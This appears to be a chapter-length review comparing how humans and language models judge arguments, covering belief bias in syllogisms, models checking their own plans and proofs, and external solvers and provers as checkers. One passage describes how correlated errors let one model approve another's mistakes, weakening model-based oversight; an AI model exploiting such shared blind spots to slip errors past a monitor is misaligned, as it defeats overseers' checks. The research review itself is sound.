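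Evans and colleagues then tested other explanations for the result. In a second experiment, with 64 students, some saw only the premises without the passage, and the pattern was the same. In a third, the experimenters put more stress on logical necessity and repeated the key instruction at the end, but the 32 students still accepted 67% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, also found the effect in a larger group. Their 157 participants were slower and less accurate when validity and believability conflicted.

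The second experiment, in which 48 students explained their answers aloud, gives some support to Locke's belief in a native faculty. When the argument was valid but its conclusion unbelievable, 24 of the 25 students who mentioned both premises accepted it, compared with 5 of the 23 who did not. Students who attended to the premises may have seen that the conclusion followed without using any rules. But they may have decided first and then mentioned the premises to justify the decision, a possibility that Evans and colleagues take seriously.

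They also suggest that people uncritically accept conclusions they agree with and examine the logic only when they disagree. If so, re-reading is least useful to someone who already believes the conclusion. They further suggest that students confuse "the premises don't rule this out" with "the premises prove this". The two solver runs in Charlie's case distinguish between the two.

### The same test on language models

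Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, found a similar pattern in models of the time. Most models responded to the logical structure of syllogisms, as people did, but the content also strongly affected their verdicts. On simpler inferences, both people and models were accurate, and content made little difference.

By 2025 the size of the effect varied widely between models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models, and 12 did better when logic agreed with belief. The average gap was 10.8 percentage points, but few models were near the average.

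| Model | Accuracy when logic and belief agree | Accuracy when they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% |

Size alone doesn't explain the ranking, because GPT-OSS-20B is much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B. Writing out the reasoning doesn't explain it either, because the "Thinking" version of Qwen3-Next reasons at length before it answers and still has a gap of 28 points. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a chain of thought often carries the same bias as a direct answer. In one case, a model called an invalid syllogism a "classic example" of a valid argument, apparently because its conclusion, that no birds are cows, is true.

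Content may affect models' judgements of validity partly because of how the models represent validity and plausibility. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2026) reports that the relation between the two representations in a model predicts how strongly content affects its judgements. When the researchers altered the models' internal states to separate the two, the effect shrank and accuracy rose.

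In early 2026 SemEval, a regular series of competitions for language systems, ran a contest on this problem. One of its examples, in simpler words, is that not all dogs are fish and no fish are mammals, so all dogs are mammals. The conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid. The organisers measured a "content effect", ideally zero, by averaging two gaps in accuracy, one between plausible and implausible arguments of the same validity and the other between valid and invalid arguments of the same plausibility.

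Small models still did badly without help. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, asked Qwen3 4B to judge the syllogisms directly, and it was right 84.17% of the time, with a content effect of 14.67. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, tested a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, which left much less to correct. On its own it reached 98.43% on the English test, with a content effect of 2.13. That is three errors on 191 arguments, although their discussion describes four. Two were invalid arguments with plausible conclusions, and two were valid arguments that the model rejected because of phrases such as "a number of".

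A content effect of 2.13 is about what chance would produce. The English test had only about 48 arguments in each of its four groups, so a few random errors make the groups look unequal. Kartáč and colleagues calculated that an unbiased system with 98% accuracy would show an effect of about 2.3. They found that only four submissions to the English contest had an effect larger than chance could explain. Some of those submissions used solvers or tables of rules, so this finding is weak evidence about models working alone. The Gemini result is better evidence, and it shows that the model's belief bias on short English syllogisms is too small for this test to detect.

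A formal checker would therefore have added very little there. But a syllogism is about the easiest argument to judge by form, with only 256 possible arrangements, of which 24 are valid. *DERELAB* (2026) used a less tidy task, testing how models revise a conclusion when new evidence goes against it and the rules have exceptions. It found a related bias, significant confirmation bias, in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Qwen3-32B had one of the largest gaps, 0.670 on a scale where zero means no bias. With extended thinking, its gap on the same kind of reasoning fell to 0.008, so longer reasoning sometimes removes a bias, though it did not for Qwen3-Next on syllogisms.

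### Why a test of form cannot share the bias

With letters in place of words, the arguments in the last two rows of the cigarette table both become "no A are B, some C are B, so some A are not C". A program that applies fixed rules to those symbols must give the same verdict on both, but the students accepted one 92% of the time and the other 8%.

In the SemEval contest, Muhamad and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each English syllogism in a standard form using letters, and a short program then looked up the form in a table of valid ones. This method judged all 191 syllogisms correctly, three or four more than the model alone. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, also used a lookup of the 24 valid forms and earned a perfect score.

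These checks depend on translating the argument into letters correctly, and the translator can still see the original words. In Muhamad and colleagues' worked example, the first premise is that some housecats enjoy chasing mice. The translation changes this to "all felines are animals", which is true and believable but is not what the premise said. The argument is invalid both before and after the change, so the verdict is still right. This may be only a slip in preparing the example, but it shows how a translator's beliefs could affect a test that doesn't consider whether statements are believable.

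Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, found that their solver, used alone, classified only 74.7% of syllogisms correctly because faulty translations made many valid arguments appear invalid. Its content effect score was 26.28, although it was about equally accurate on believable and unbelievable arguments. The score also rises when a system labels too many arguments invalid, so a high score does not necessarily indicate belief bias.

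Formal notation doesn't remove the bias if a model still does the judging. When Kartáč and colleagues had Qwen3 4B judge the translated formulas, its accuracy was 79.22%, lower than on the original English, and its content effect rose to 20.21. The formulas still contained words such as "computer", so their meaning could sway the model. When a theorem prover (a program that searches for a proof) judged the formulas instead, its accuracy was 95.83%.

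The prover also exposed mistakes in the answer key. Kartáč and colleagues' system disagreed with the key on 21 cases in their validation set, and they traced ten of these to wrong labels. In one, the premises are that all animals are flightless and all birds are animals, and the conclusion is that all birds are flightless. The key marked this argument invalid, although the conclusion follows from the premises. Belief bias would produce this error, though it may not have been the cause.

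### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have compared rules with judgement in prediction for longer and on a much larger scale. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which experts and statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as success in training or whether a prisoner would reoffend. In nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the expert.

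*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%, so the two performed about equally well in roughly half. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes the formula as "almost invariably equal to or superior", which is accurate but makes the results sound more one-sided than they were. When accuracy is similar, the formula may still be preferable because it is usually much cheaper to run.

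Part of the formula's advantage is consistency. It always gives the same answer for the same information, while an expert may weigh the same symptom differently from one day to the next. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg fitted formulas to clinicians' own diagnoses, and the formulas were more accurate on average than the clinicians. The random errors in single diagnoses cancel out in the fitting, as they do in the majority verdicts described earlier.

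Meehl also gave a well-known example of when to overrule a formula. Suppose a very reliable formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg. Someone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula, which doesn't account for the injury. But experts too often think they have found such an exception, and overrule the formula when they shouldn't.

A prediction formula differs from a rule of logic because it summarises past cases and will be wrong about some new ones, whereas a valid argument form has no exceptions. Both are consistent, but both depend on people to supply the right information. A clinician's rating entered into a formula can be wrong, just as a translation entered into a solver can be.

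### When trained judgement deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein had studied firefighters and others who make good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they examined why their views of experts differed so much, and agreed that intuition is reliable under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer dependable cues, and the person must have learned those cues through long practice with good feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or forecast politics years ahead do not, though they may feel just as confident.

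Deductive arguments meet the first condition perfectly, because the same form is always valid or always invalid. But feedback on them is unreliable. Someone who accepts a bad argument may find out if its conclusion turns out to be false, but gets no such correction if the conclusion is true. This could help explain why the students found the third argument in the table so hard to reject. A developer who rewards a model only for correct final answers likewise leaves bad reasoning uncorrected when the answer is right.

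Results about people are useful here mainly as a source of ideas for what to test in models. People wrote most of the text that models learn from, so it was reasonable to look for belief bias in models, and Dasgupta and colleagues found it. The argument from consistency may also apply to models, since Muhamad and colleagues note that Gemini 3 Flash can misjudge different syllogisms on different runs.

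Human error rates don't predict a model's error rates. The Plymouth students were right 27% of the time when logic and belief conflicted, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 98.6% of the time in a separate test. The causes of error may differ too. A student may be tired or may not bother to check an agreeable conclusion, but neither explanation obviously applies to a model. A developer can also give a model far more corrected practice than any student gets. A model with little belief bias can still make errors that people rarely make, such as mishandling the phrase "a number of".

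### Giving a model the rules

If stated rules help people, a developer might state them to the model. Yi Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, first tested whether models learn rules from examples. They trained models on five basic mathematical tasks and varied which examples the training included. A model that has learned the rule for addition should still add two numbers correctly when the training data contain no similar sums, but these models relied on the similar sums.

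The researchers then trained GPT-3.5-turbo to quote the relevant rule at each step and follow it. After training on addition of numbers with one to five digits, it could add numbers with up to twelve. It did far better than with the usual training on worked examples, which show the steps but not the rules behind them. Explicit rules raised accuracy here on a task where the same few rules apply to problems of any length.

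Putting rules in the prompt without further training had a smaller effect. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* found that detailed rules gave models some ability on unfamiliar tasks but no advantage on tasks they already knew. Locke would have expected the second result, because his gentlewoman with the fever gains nothing from a rule about what she already sees, though a rule might help her with an unfamiliar card game.

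Prompting experiments on syllogisms give mixed evidence on whether stating the rules helps. Akinfaderin and Diallo gave Llama 4 Maverick seven worked examples together with explicit rules of validity, and its content effect was 3.83. When the examples came with step-by-step reasoning, including one that warned about believable conclusions, the effect rose to 10.11. Qwen3-32B, however, did better with step-by-step reasoning. Averaged over the models, the content effect was lowest with a minimal prompt that only asked the model to identify the logical structure before answering. These comparisons used 200 syllogisms, and by the formula of Kartáč and colleagues an unbiased model of similar accuracy would score between 5 and 6.5 by chance, so the ranking of the prompts is uncertain. The results give no sign that stating the rules reliably removes the bias.

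Training can also teach a model to attend to form without stating any rule. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on syllogisms in which placeholders replaced the names of real things, so the model had to rely on structure. It reached 96.34% accuracy without a solver, compared with the 95.29% that Kartáč and colleagues achieved on the English test with a smaller model and a theorem prover. The difference is two arguments out of 191, which is too few to show which method is better. The result does show that a model can reach this level of accuracy on such arguments without a formal checker.

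Developers can also use a solver during training and leave it out afterwards. For *LogicTrack*, Hu and colleagues collected about 6,000 examples in which a model took a step that failed the solver's check, went back and replaced it with one that passed. They trained models on these examples, with a special marker for going back, so that the finished model could detect and correct a bad step without the solver. They report benefits across several benchmarks and models. However, the finished model still determines when to go back, and no outside check tests whether the steps it keeps are valid.

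## A model's own check compared with an external one

For some puzzles, a short program can determine with certainty whether an answer is right. These puzzles come with a formal description, so no model has to translate them, and the program by construction catches 100% of the errors that the model's own check misses. An experiment on such puzzles can still measure how many errors the model misses, which is the maximum number of additional errors a formal checker could catch.

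### GPT-4 as its own critic

Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tested GPT-4 on Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which a hand moves blocks one at a time from one arrangement to another. A plan is correct if the rules allow each move at the point it is made and the blocks end up in the required arrangement. GPT-4 wrote a plan, and a second call to GPT-4 judged it. If the judge rejected the plan, GPT-4 received the criticism and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. In another version, the judge was VAL, a program that checks each move in turn against the rules.

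GPT-4's first plan was correct in 40 of 100 puzzles. The final plan was correct in 55 when GPT-4 checked its own plans, and in 88 when the external validator VAL checked them. In the self-checked runs, GPT-4 approved 92 of the final plans, but 38 of those were wrong.

The judge accepted 38 of the system's 45 wrong final plans, or 84%. This figure makes the judge look more lenient than it was, because the loop stops at the first approval. Every wrong plan it approves is counted, but those it rejects go back for another try and usually drop out of the count. Still, a user sees only the final plans, and 41% of the approved ones were wrong.

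*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested the judge on larger sets of proposed answers and added three puzzles. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24 (for 1, 1, 4 and 6, one answer is 1 × 1 × 4 × 6). In graph colouring, the player colours points so that no two linked points share a colour. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with misleading names for the moves, such as "succumb".

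| Puzzle | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted | Right answers GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% |

The judge rejected nearly everything in graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, so the low figures for them in the first column don't show skill. Of 500 colourings it approved 30, and 25 of those were wrong. It accepted a slightly larger share of the wrong colourings than of the right ones, so its approval was no evidence that a colouring was right. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 was given expressions that all equal 24. It calculated the value as 24 for 81.6% of them but called only 79.1% correct, so it sometimes got the right value and still rejected the answer.

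### Guessing repeatedly

Stechly and colleagues then had either the judge or a verifier that is always right check GPT-4's answers between attempts. In a control, GPT-4 received no criticism and no record of its earlier attempts. It answered the original question repeatedly until the verifier confirmed a right answer.

| Puzzle | One answer | Own check | Verifier says only right or wrong | Verifier names the first error | Verifier picks from 15 fresh guesses | Vote among 15 fresh guesses |
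|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 14% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 42% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 4% |

On three of the four puzzles, GPT-4 did worse when it checked its own answers than with no check, because it rejected correct answers and then ended on wrong ones. A correct external verifier raised the score on all four.

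Most of that gain came from selection. In the control, the verifier gave no explanations, yet scores rose almost as much as with them, and 25 fresh guesses did better still (42% on the Game of 24 and 44% on graph colouring). Without the verifier, extra guesses did not help much. A vote among 15 of GPT-4's own guesses, shown in the last column, scored about the same as a single guess. So GPT-4 often produced a right answer among its guesses but could not identify it.

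Naming the first error helped on Blocksworld, an exception that Stechly and colleagues pass over rather quickly when they report "very little difference" between kinds of feedback. Accuracy there was 87% when the verifier identified the first error, 60% when it only marked the answer wrong, and 68% with fresh guesses. Even so, fresh guesses account for 28 of the 47 points by which the best verifier improved on a single answer. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) reports something similar from a more recent planning study, in which specific external feedback occasionally fixed a nearly correct plan but did not reliably produce usable ones.

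The control also shows that a verifier can't select a right answer the model never produces. If each Blocksworld guess had an independent 40% chance of being right, 15 guesses would solve nearly every puzzle. They solved 68, so GPT-4 kept failing on the same puzzles. The scores in the table therefore depend on both the verifier's ability to spot errors and the model's ability to produce a better answer. Only the first matters to someone who just wants to know whether a given argument is wrong.

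### The planning test on later models

GPT-4 is an old model, and its failure in 2023 is weak evidence about its successors. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind repeated the planning test with models from October 2024 and got a very different result. Their system gave Gemini 1.5 Pro sixteen worked plans to imitate, let it criticise its own plan, and allowed up to ten revisions.

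| Puzzle | First plan | Own check | Correct verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Package deliveries | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Package deliveries, harder set | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |

With a vote among five critiques, the model's own check reached 89.3% on the smaller Blocksworld puzzles, compared with 91.5% for the verifier, a difference within the margins of error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved, from 68.0% to 89.5%, but the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld.

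The gap widened again, to 13 points, on larger puzzles with up to seven blocks. Most of the remaining mistakes were wrong plans that the model accepted, and it hardly ever rejected a right one. The comparison also favors the method, because the model made between 6 and 14 calls per puzzle in these experiments, while the baseline was a single plan. Part of the improvement may come from having more attempts.

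The result depended heavily on the wording of the critique prompt, which set out the rules of the puzzle and told the model to take the actions in order, check that the conditions for each one held, and write down the resulting state. When Bohnet and colleagues removed the instruction to verify each action, the score rose only from 56.1% to 57.5%, which is within the margin of error. The model's own check therefore worked when it carried out, in words, much the same procedure that VAL carries out mechanically, which is closer to Leibniz's kind of test than to Locke's. This kind of check also requires the rules to be available, as they are for a planning puzzle but usually aren't for an argument in a newspaper.

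Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, complicate the comparison because they check their work along the way. Lu and colleagues searched open models' outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of those from DeepSeek's models, but in only 1–2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A separate self-check afterwards added very little for Qwen3 and DeepSeek, and rather more for the older two.

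They suggest that re-reading brings only a small gain because the first answer has already been through a check. If so, the remaining errors are ones the model has already had a chance to catch, and the small gain does not mean that it is bad at checking. A formal checker has to be measured against those remaining errors. But training Qwen models to reason did also make them worse at checking themselves. They became more likely to accept their own wrong answers, even as they became better at judging answers from unrelated models.

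### Models trained to check proofs

Mathematical proofs are a harder test than puzzles because no short program can check a proof written in ordinary language. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind still wrote such proofs well enough to reach gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils in which human experts grade every step.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built a system of this kind. The researchers began with a problem also seen in the planning experiments. A model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws in it.

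The researchers therefore trained the verifier first. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed), and the verifier received a higher reward the closer its scores were to theirs. But it could still give a bad proof the right score while reporting a flaw that wasn't there, so the researchers added another model to check whether the reported flaws existed. As scored by that model, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

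The model that writes the proofs then learned to assess them as well. Leaving aside a requirement about format, its reward was

reward = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own assessment).

A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment scores 1. A fatally flawed proof scores 0.24 if the model accurately describes it as fatally flawed, and 0 if the model presents it as perfect. The model therefore scores highest by finding and repairing its mistakes before it answers. If it can't repair them, it scores higher by reporting them than by presenting the proof as perfect.

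The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, when the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own checks. Those checks were good, though. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 of them, and on most of the other problems the model had identified the real faults.

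This is the best evidence that a model can check long arguments without a formal language, but it comes from 24 contest problems, too few to show how often a wrong proof would pass 64 checks. The method also took a lot of computation, since the system started each problem with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 analyses before any revision. And the model first learned to check proofs from mathematicians' marks, which aren't available in a field where nobody has marked a model's attempts.

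### How many flawed steps get through

Success in a contest shows that a system can find a good proof, but not that it will reject every bad one. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the second ability directly in *Hard2Verify*. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 answer 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions and found 780 steps flawed.

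The next table gives the error rates implied by the published averages. The higher rate is assumed to be for flawed steps, because the verifiers in this test tended to accept steps.

| Model as verifier | Flawed steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | about 21% | about 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 21% | about 12% |
| gpt-oss-120B | about 38% | about 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 56% | about 3% |
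| Llama 3.3 70B | about 90% | about 2% |

Weak verifiers passed nearly everything, the opposite of GPT-4's behaviour on graph colouring. In a typical miss, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input.

The figures for the strong models may somewhat understate how well they find errors. The experts marked a step as flawed if it rested on an earlier mistake, so a verifier that caught the original error but passed the steps that depended on it would be scored wrong on each of those steps. GPT-5 missed at most about 14% of flawed solutions when flagging one step was enough to mark the whole solution as flawed.

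Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so some of those errors must have been hard to see, and favouritism may not fully explain the result. Pandit and colleagues also found that all three models generally judged steps more accurately than they wrote them, which is encouraging for having models check their own work.

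By 2026 a smaller and newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, found about 90% of these flawed steps. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) ran it eight times on each solution and counted a step as caught if any run flagged it. They also tested it on 100 research mathematics papers with known errors that their authors had later corrected. After eight runs the model still missed roughly 40% of these errors. It also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, though some of those may have been right. This is a hard test, because the papers' own authors had missed the errors when they posted them.

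In another test, GPT-5.5 looked for 24 errors that mathematicians had reported in proofs by AI systems. One run found 54% of them, and about three-quarters of its objections were justified. Repeated runs found almost nothing new, so the model must have been missing the same errors each time rather than different ones by chance.

Barkallah and colleagues had the model first rewrite each proof as small modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. The model then judged each module separately. This method, which uses the kind of rewriting Locke recommended, raised the share of errors found in one run from 54% to 66%, or about three more of the 24 errors. In one of their examples, a solution to an olympiad problem proves that a set never contains both a number and its negative, but later relies on all the nonzero numbers in the set having the same sign. The set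 {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. This slip is easy to miss in a long proof but obvious when the two statements are side by side.

### Whether a second model would catch them

A second model can catch errors that the first keeps missing, to the extent that the two make different mistakes. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, models from unrelated families were the most useful verifiers, and models checking their own work were the least useful. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes.

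Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that when two models both missed a multiple-choice question in one large collection, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In another collection, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. When one model judged the others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it approved wrong answers that it would also have given.

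These percentages measure something different from the 9.6% overlap between Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 mentioned earlier. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong. If a second model fails on a fifth of the questions the first gets wrong, and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, it shares 12% of the first model's errors and would be a useful check on the rest.

How often models fail on the same questions matters just as much. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so, as in the Game of 24, the right answer was nearly always among those the models gave, but their agreement was a poor way to find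 it.

Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate how often models make the same errors, because they often include one tempting wrong option that people would also choose. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) avoids this by looking at forecasts. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. A forecasting error isn't a faulty inference, so the 0.77 figure shouldn't be applied to proofs.

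As mentioned earlier, more accurate models tend to share more mistakes, which is probably more worrying than any single figure. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. A second model may therefore be a good substitute for a formal checker today, in the many cases where the two models differ, but a worse one later, when the few remaining errors are the ones they share.

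### Are own checks enough?

For puzzles with stated rules and short answers, a capable model that works through the rules step by step checks answers almost as well as a perfect verifier. But the perfect verifier for these puzzles is a short program that takes almost no compute, so there is little reason not to use it.

The better argument for having a model check its own work is that formal checks are often unavailable in research mathematics. Barkallah and colleagues point out that formal libraries lack much of modern mathematics, and that experts can need months or years to formalize a piece of research even with help from AI. A model's own check that finds half the errors the same day may be more useful than a formal check that finds all of them a year later. DeepSeek's results suggest that training can raise the share of errors a model finds well above half, at least on problems like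 those in the training data.

Passing many of a model's own checks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the checks can all miss the same flaw. Suppose each check has an even chance of missing a certain flaw. If the checks were independent, the chance of all 64 missing it would be less than one in ten billion billion. But if the model has a blind spot for that flaw, 64 checks provide about as much evidence as one, and GPT-5.5's repeated runs suggest that such blind spots are common in research-level proofs. A proof assistant's kernel does not share those blind spots, although the translation into formal language that it depends on may.

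*VeryTrace* (2026) comes close to a direct comparison because it changes only the checker and keeps the rest of the system fixed. The system puts a model's reasoning into a structured form and tests parts of it mechanically. When the researchers replaced the mechanical tests with audits by a language model, results generally got worse, most clearly on contest mathematics and planning and as the reasoning grew longer. This suggests that the mechanical tests caught some errors that models about as strong as Qwen3-Next and Llama 3.3 70B missed, but it doesn't show what share they caught, because the researchers measured how often the whole system succeeded.

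## Reasoning in words compared with handing the problem to a solver

In the experiments so far, a language model wrote an argument or a plan, and a model or a program then judged it. Alternatively, the language model can just translate the problem into a formal language and leave the reasoning to a solver. This removes the model's inference mistakes but leaves its translation mistakes. Which method gives more right answers depends on which kind of mistake the model makes more often on the problem at hand.

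### Translate, then solve

Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) built one of the first systems of this kind, *Logic-LM*. A language model translates the problem and the question into formulas, a solver derives the answer, and a last step puts the answer back into ordinary words. For example, if the solver returns "convertible 1, tractor 2, minivan 3", the last step reports that the convertible is the oldest. If the solver can't parse the formulas, the system can send the error message back to the model for another attempt.

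The table shows GPT-4's results before any such revision.

| Problems | Reasoning in words | With a solver |
|---|---|---|
| Five-step deductions about invented characters (PrOntoQA) | 98.8% | 83.2% |
| Deductions of up to five steps from facts and rules (ProofWriter) | 68.1% | 79.7% |
| Logic problems written by experts (FOLIO) | 70.6% | 78.9% |
| Putting objects in order (LogicalDeduction) | 75.3% | 87.6% |
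| Law-school admission puzzles (AR-LSAT) | 35.1% | 43.0% |

GPT-4's translations of the law-school puzzles ran only 32.6% of the time. For the rest, the system used GPT-4's answer in words, so its 43.0% accuracy combines results from both methods. On the puzzles that did run, the solver was right 60% of the time, and the published totals imply that GPT-4 would have been right on about 36% of the same puzzles by reasoning in words.

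On the questions about invented characters, every translation ran, but the solver route still scored almost 16 points lower than chain of thought. Pan and colleagues suggest that chain of thought suits these questions, and those in ProofWriter, because it works forward from known facts, step by step, until it reaches the goal. The expert-written problems, the ordering problems and the law-school puzzles more often require a reasoner to make an assumption, work out what follows and rule it out. On ProofWriter, the solver route's lead grew with the depth of inference, from about 7% on questions that need none to about 39% on the deepest ones.

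### Different mistakes

*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used the same arrangement with a theorem prover and compared the questions each route got wrong. On 182 problems from FOLIO, GPT-4 was right 75.3% of the time when reasoning in words and 72.5% with the prover, and chance could easily explain the difference. But the two routes often failed on different problems. Both were wrong on 21 problems, only reasoning in words was wrong on 24, and only the prover route was wrong on 29. Of the 21 shared failures, 16 were on ambiguous or badly specified problems, so both routes failed on five sound problems.

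These counts roughly indicate how well the prover would work as a check on GPT-4's answers. If a user flagged every answer on which the two disagreed, they would flag at least 24 of the 45 wrong answers, along with 29 of the 137 right ones. GPT-4 did not review its answers first, so 24 of 45 is not the share of errors the prover would catch beyond those GPT-4 could find itself. It does show that the two methods' errors can have little overlap.

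The prover made the difference, not the formulas alone. When GPT-4 wrote the formulas and judged them itself, its mistakes closely resembled those it made in plain English. Kartáč and colleagues saw something similar when they had Qwen3 4B itself judge translated syllogisms.

The prover route's errors also lean in one direction. When the prover returned "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for reasoning in words. But it found only 60% of the true and false answers there were to find, compared with 75%, because it so often returned "uncertain". One of the examples in *LINC* shows how this happens. When a person reads a book, that person gains knowledge. Harry read the book *Walden*. So Harry gains knowledge. GPT-4's translation was roughly this:

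1. for every x and y: if person(x) and book(y) and reads(x, y), then gains-knowledge(x)
2. reads(Harry, Walden)

The prover returned "uncertain" because nothing in the formulas establishes that Harry is a person. The text doesn't state this either, but readers assume it. The missing line about Charlie's age is the same kind of gap. Adding that Harry is a person would not have been enough, because the printed formulas also omit that *Walden* is a book, which the text does state. A "true" from the prover is therefore good evidence, but an "uncertain" may mean only that the translator left something out.

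### GPT-4o on five sets of problems

In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, He and Wang (2025) asked which problems are better suited to reasoning in words and which to a solver. They tested OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o on three sets of arithmetic problems, a set of logic puzzles and a set of science questions. To use a solver, GPT-4o wrote code in Prolog, a language for stating facts and rules, or in Python with a library that solves equations or constraints. It could try up to ten times if the code contained a syntax error. Ranges in the table cover the Prolog and Python results.

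| Problems | In words | Code, no worked example | Code, after one worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 94.6% | 85.8–87.7% | – |
| The same, with the answer given and an input hidden | 90.3% | 76.2–87.6% | 87.5–87.8% |
| The same, with large numbers (GSM-Hard) | 69.1% | 71.3–75.7% | 72.6–78.0% |
| ZebraLogic puzzles, all | 28.2% | 28.9–38.1% | 58.8–71.7% |
| ZebraLogic puzzles, hard | 8.9% | 15.0–26.5% | 44.0–62.1% |
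| Science questions (EntailmentBank) | 81.8% | 27.4% | – |

The large-number problems mostly test calculation. In one, a program has 531,811 downloads in its first month, three times as many in the second, and 30% fewer than that in the third. The reasoning is no harder than with 60 downloads, but the multiplication is much easier to get wrong when working in words. On these problems, the solver adds little beyond what a calculator would.

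The puzzle results need two qualifications. He and Wang took the scores for reasoning in words from a public leaderboard, so the prompts and settings behind them differ from those of the code runs. A large part of the solver's lead also came from the worked example. Without one, the best score was 38.1%, ten points above reasoning in words. The example showed GPT-4o how to copy each sentence of the puzzle into the code as a comment and put its translation underneath. Without the example, GPT-4o tended to write a procedure for finding the answer, which meant doing part of the reasoning without writing it down and often skipping steps.

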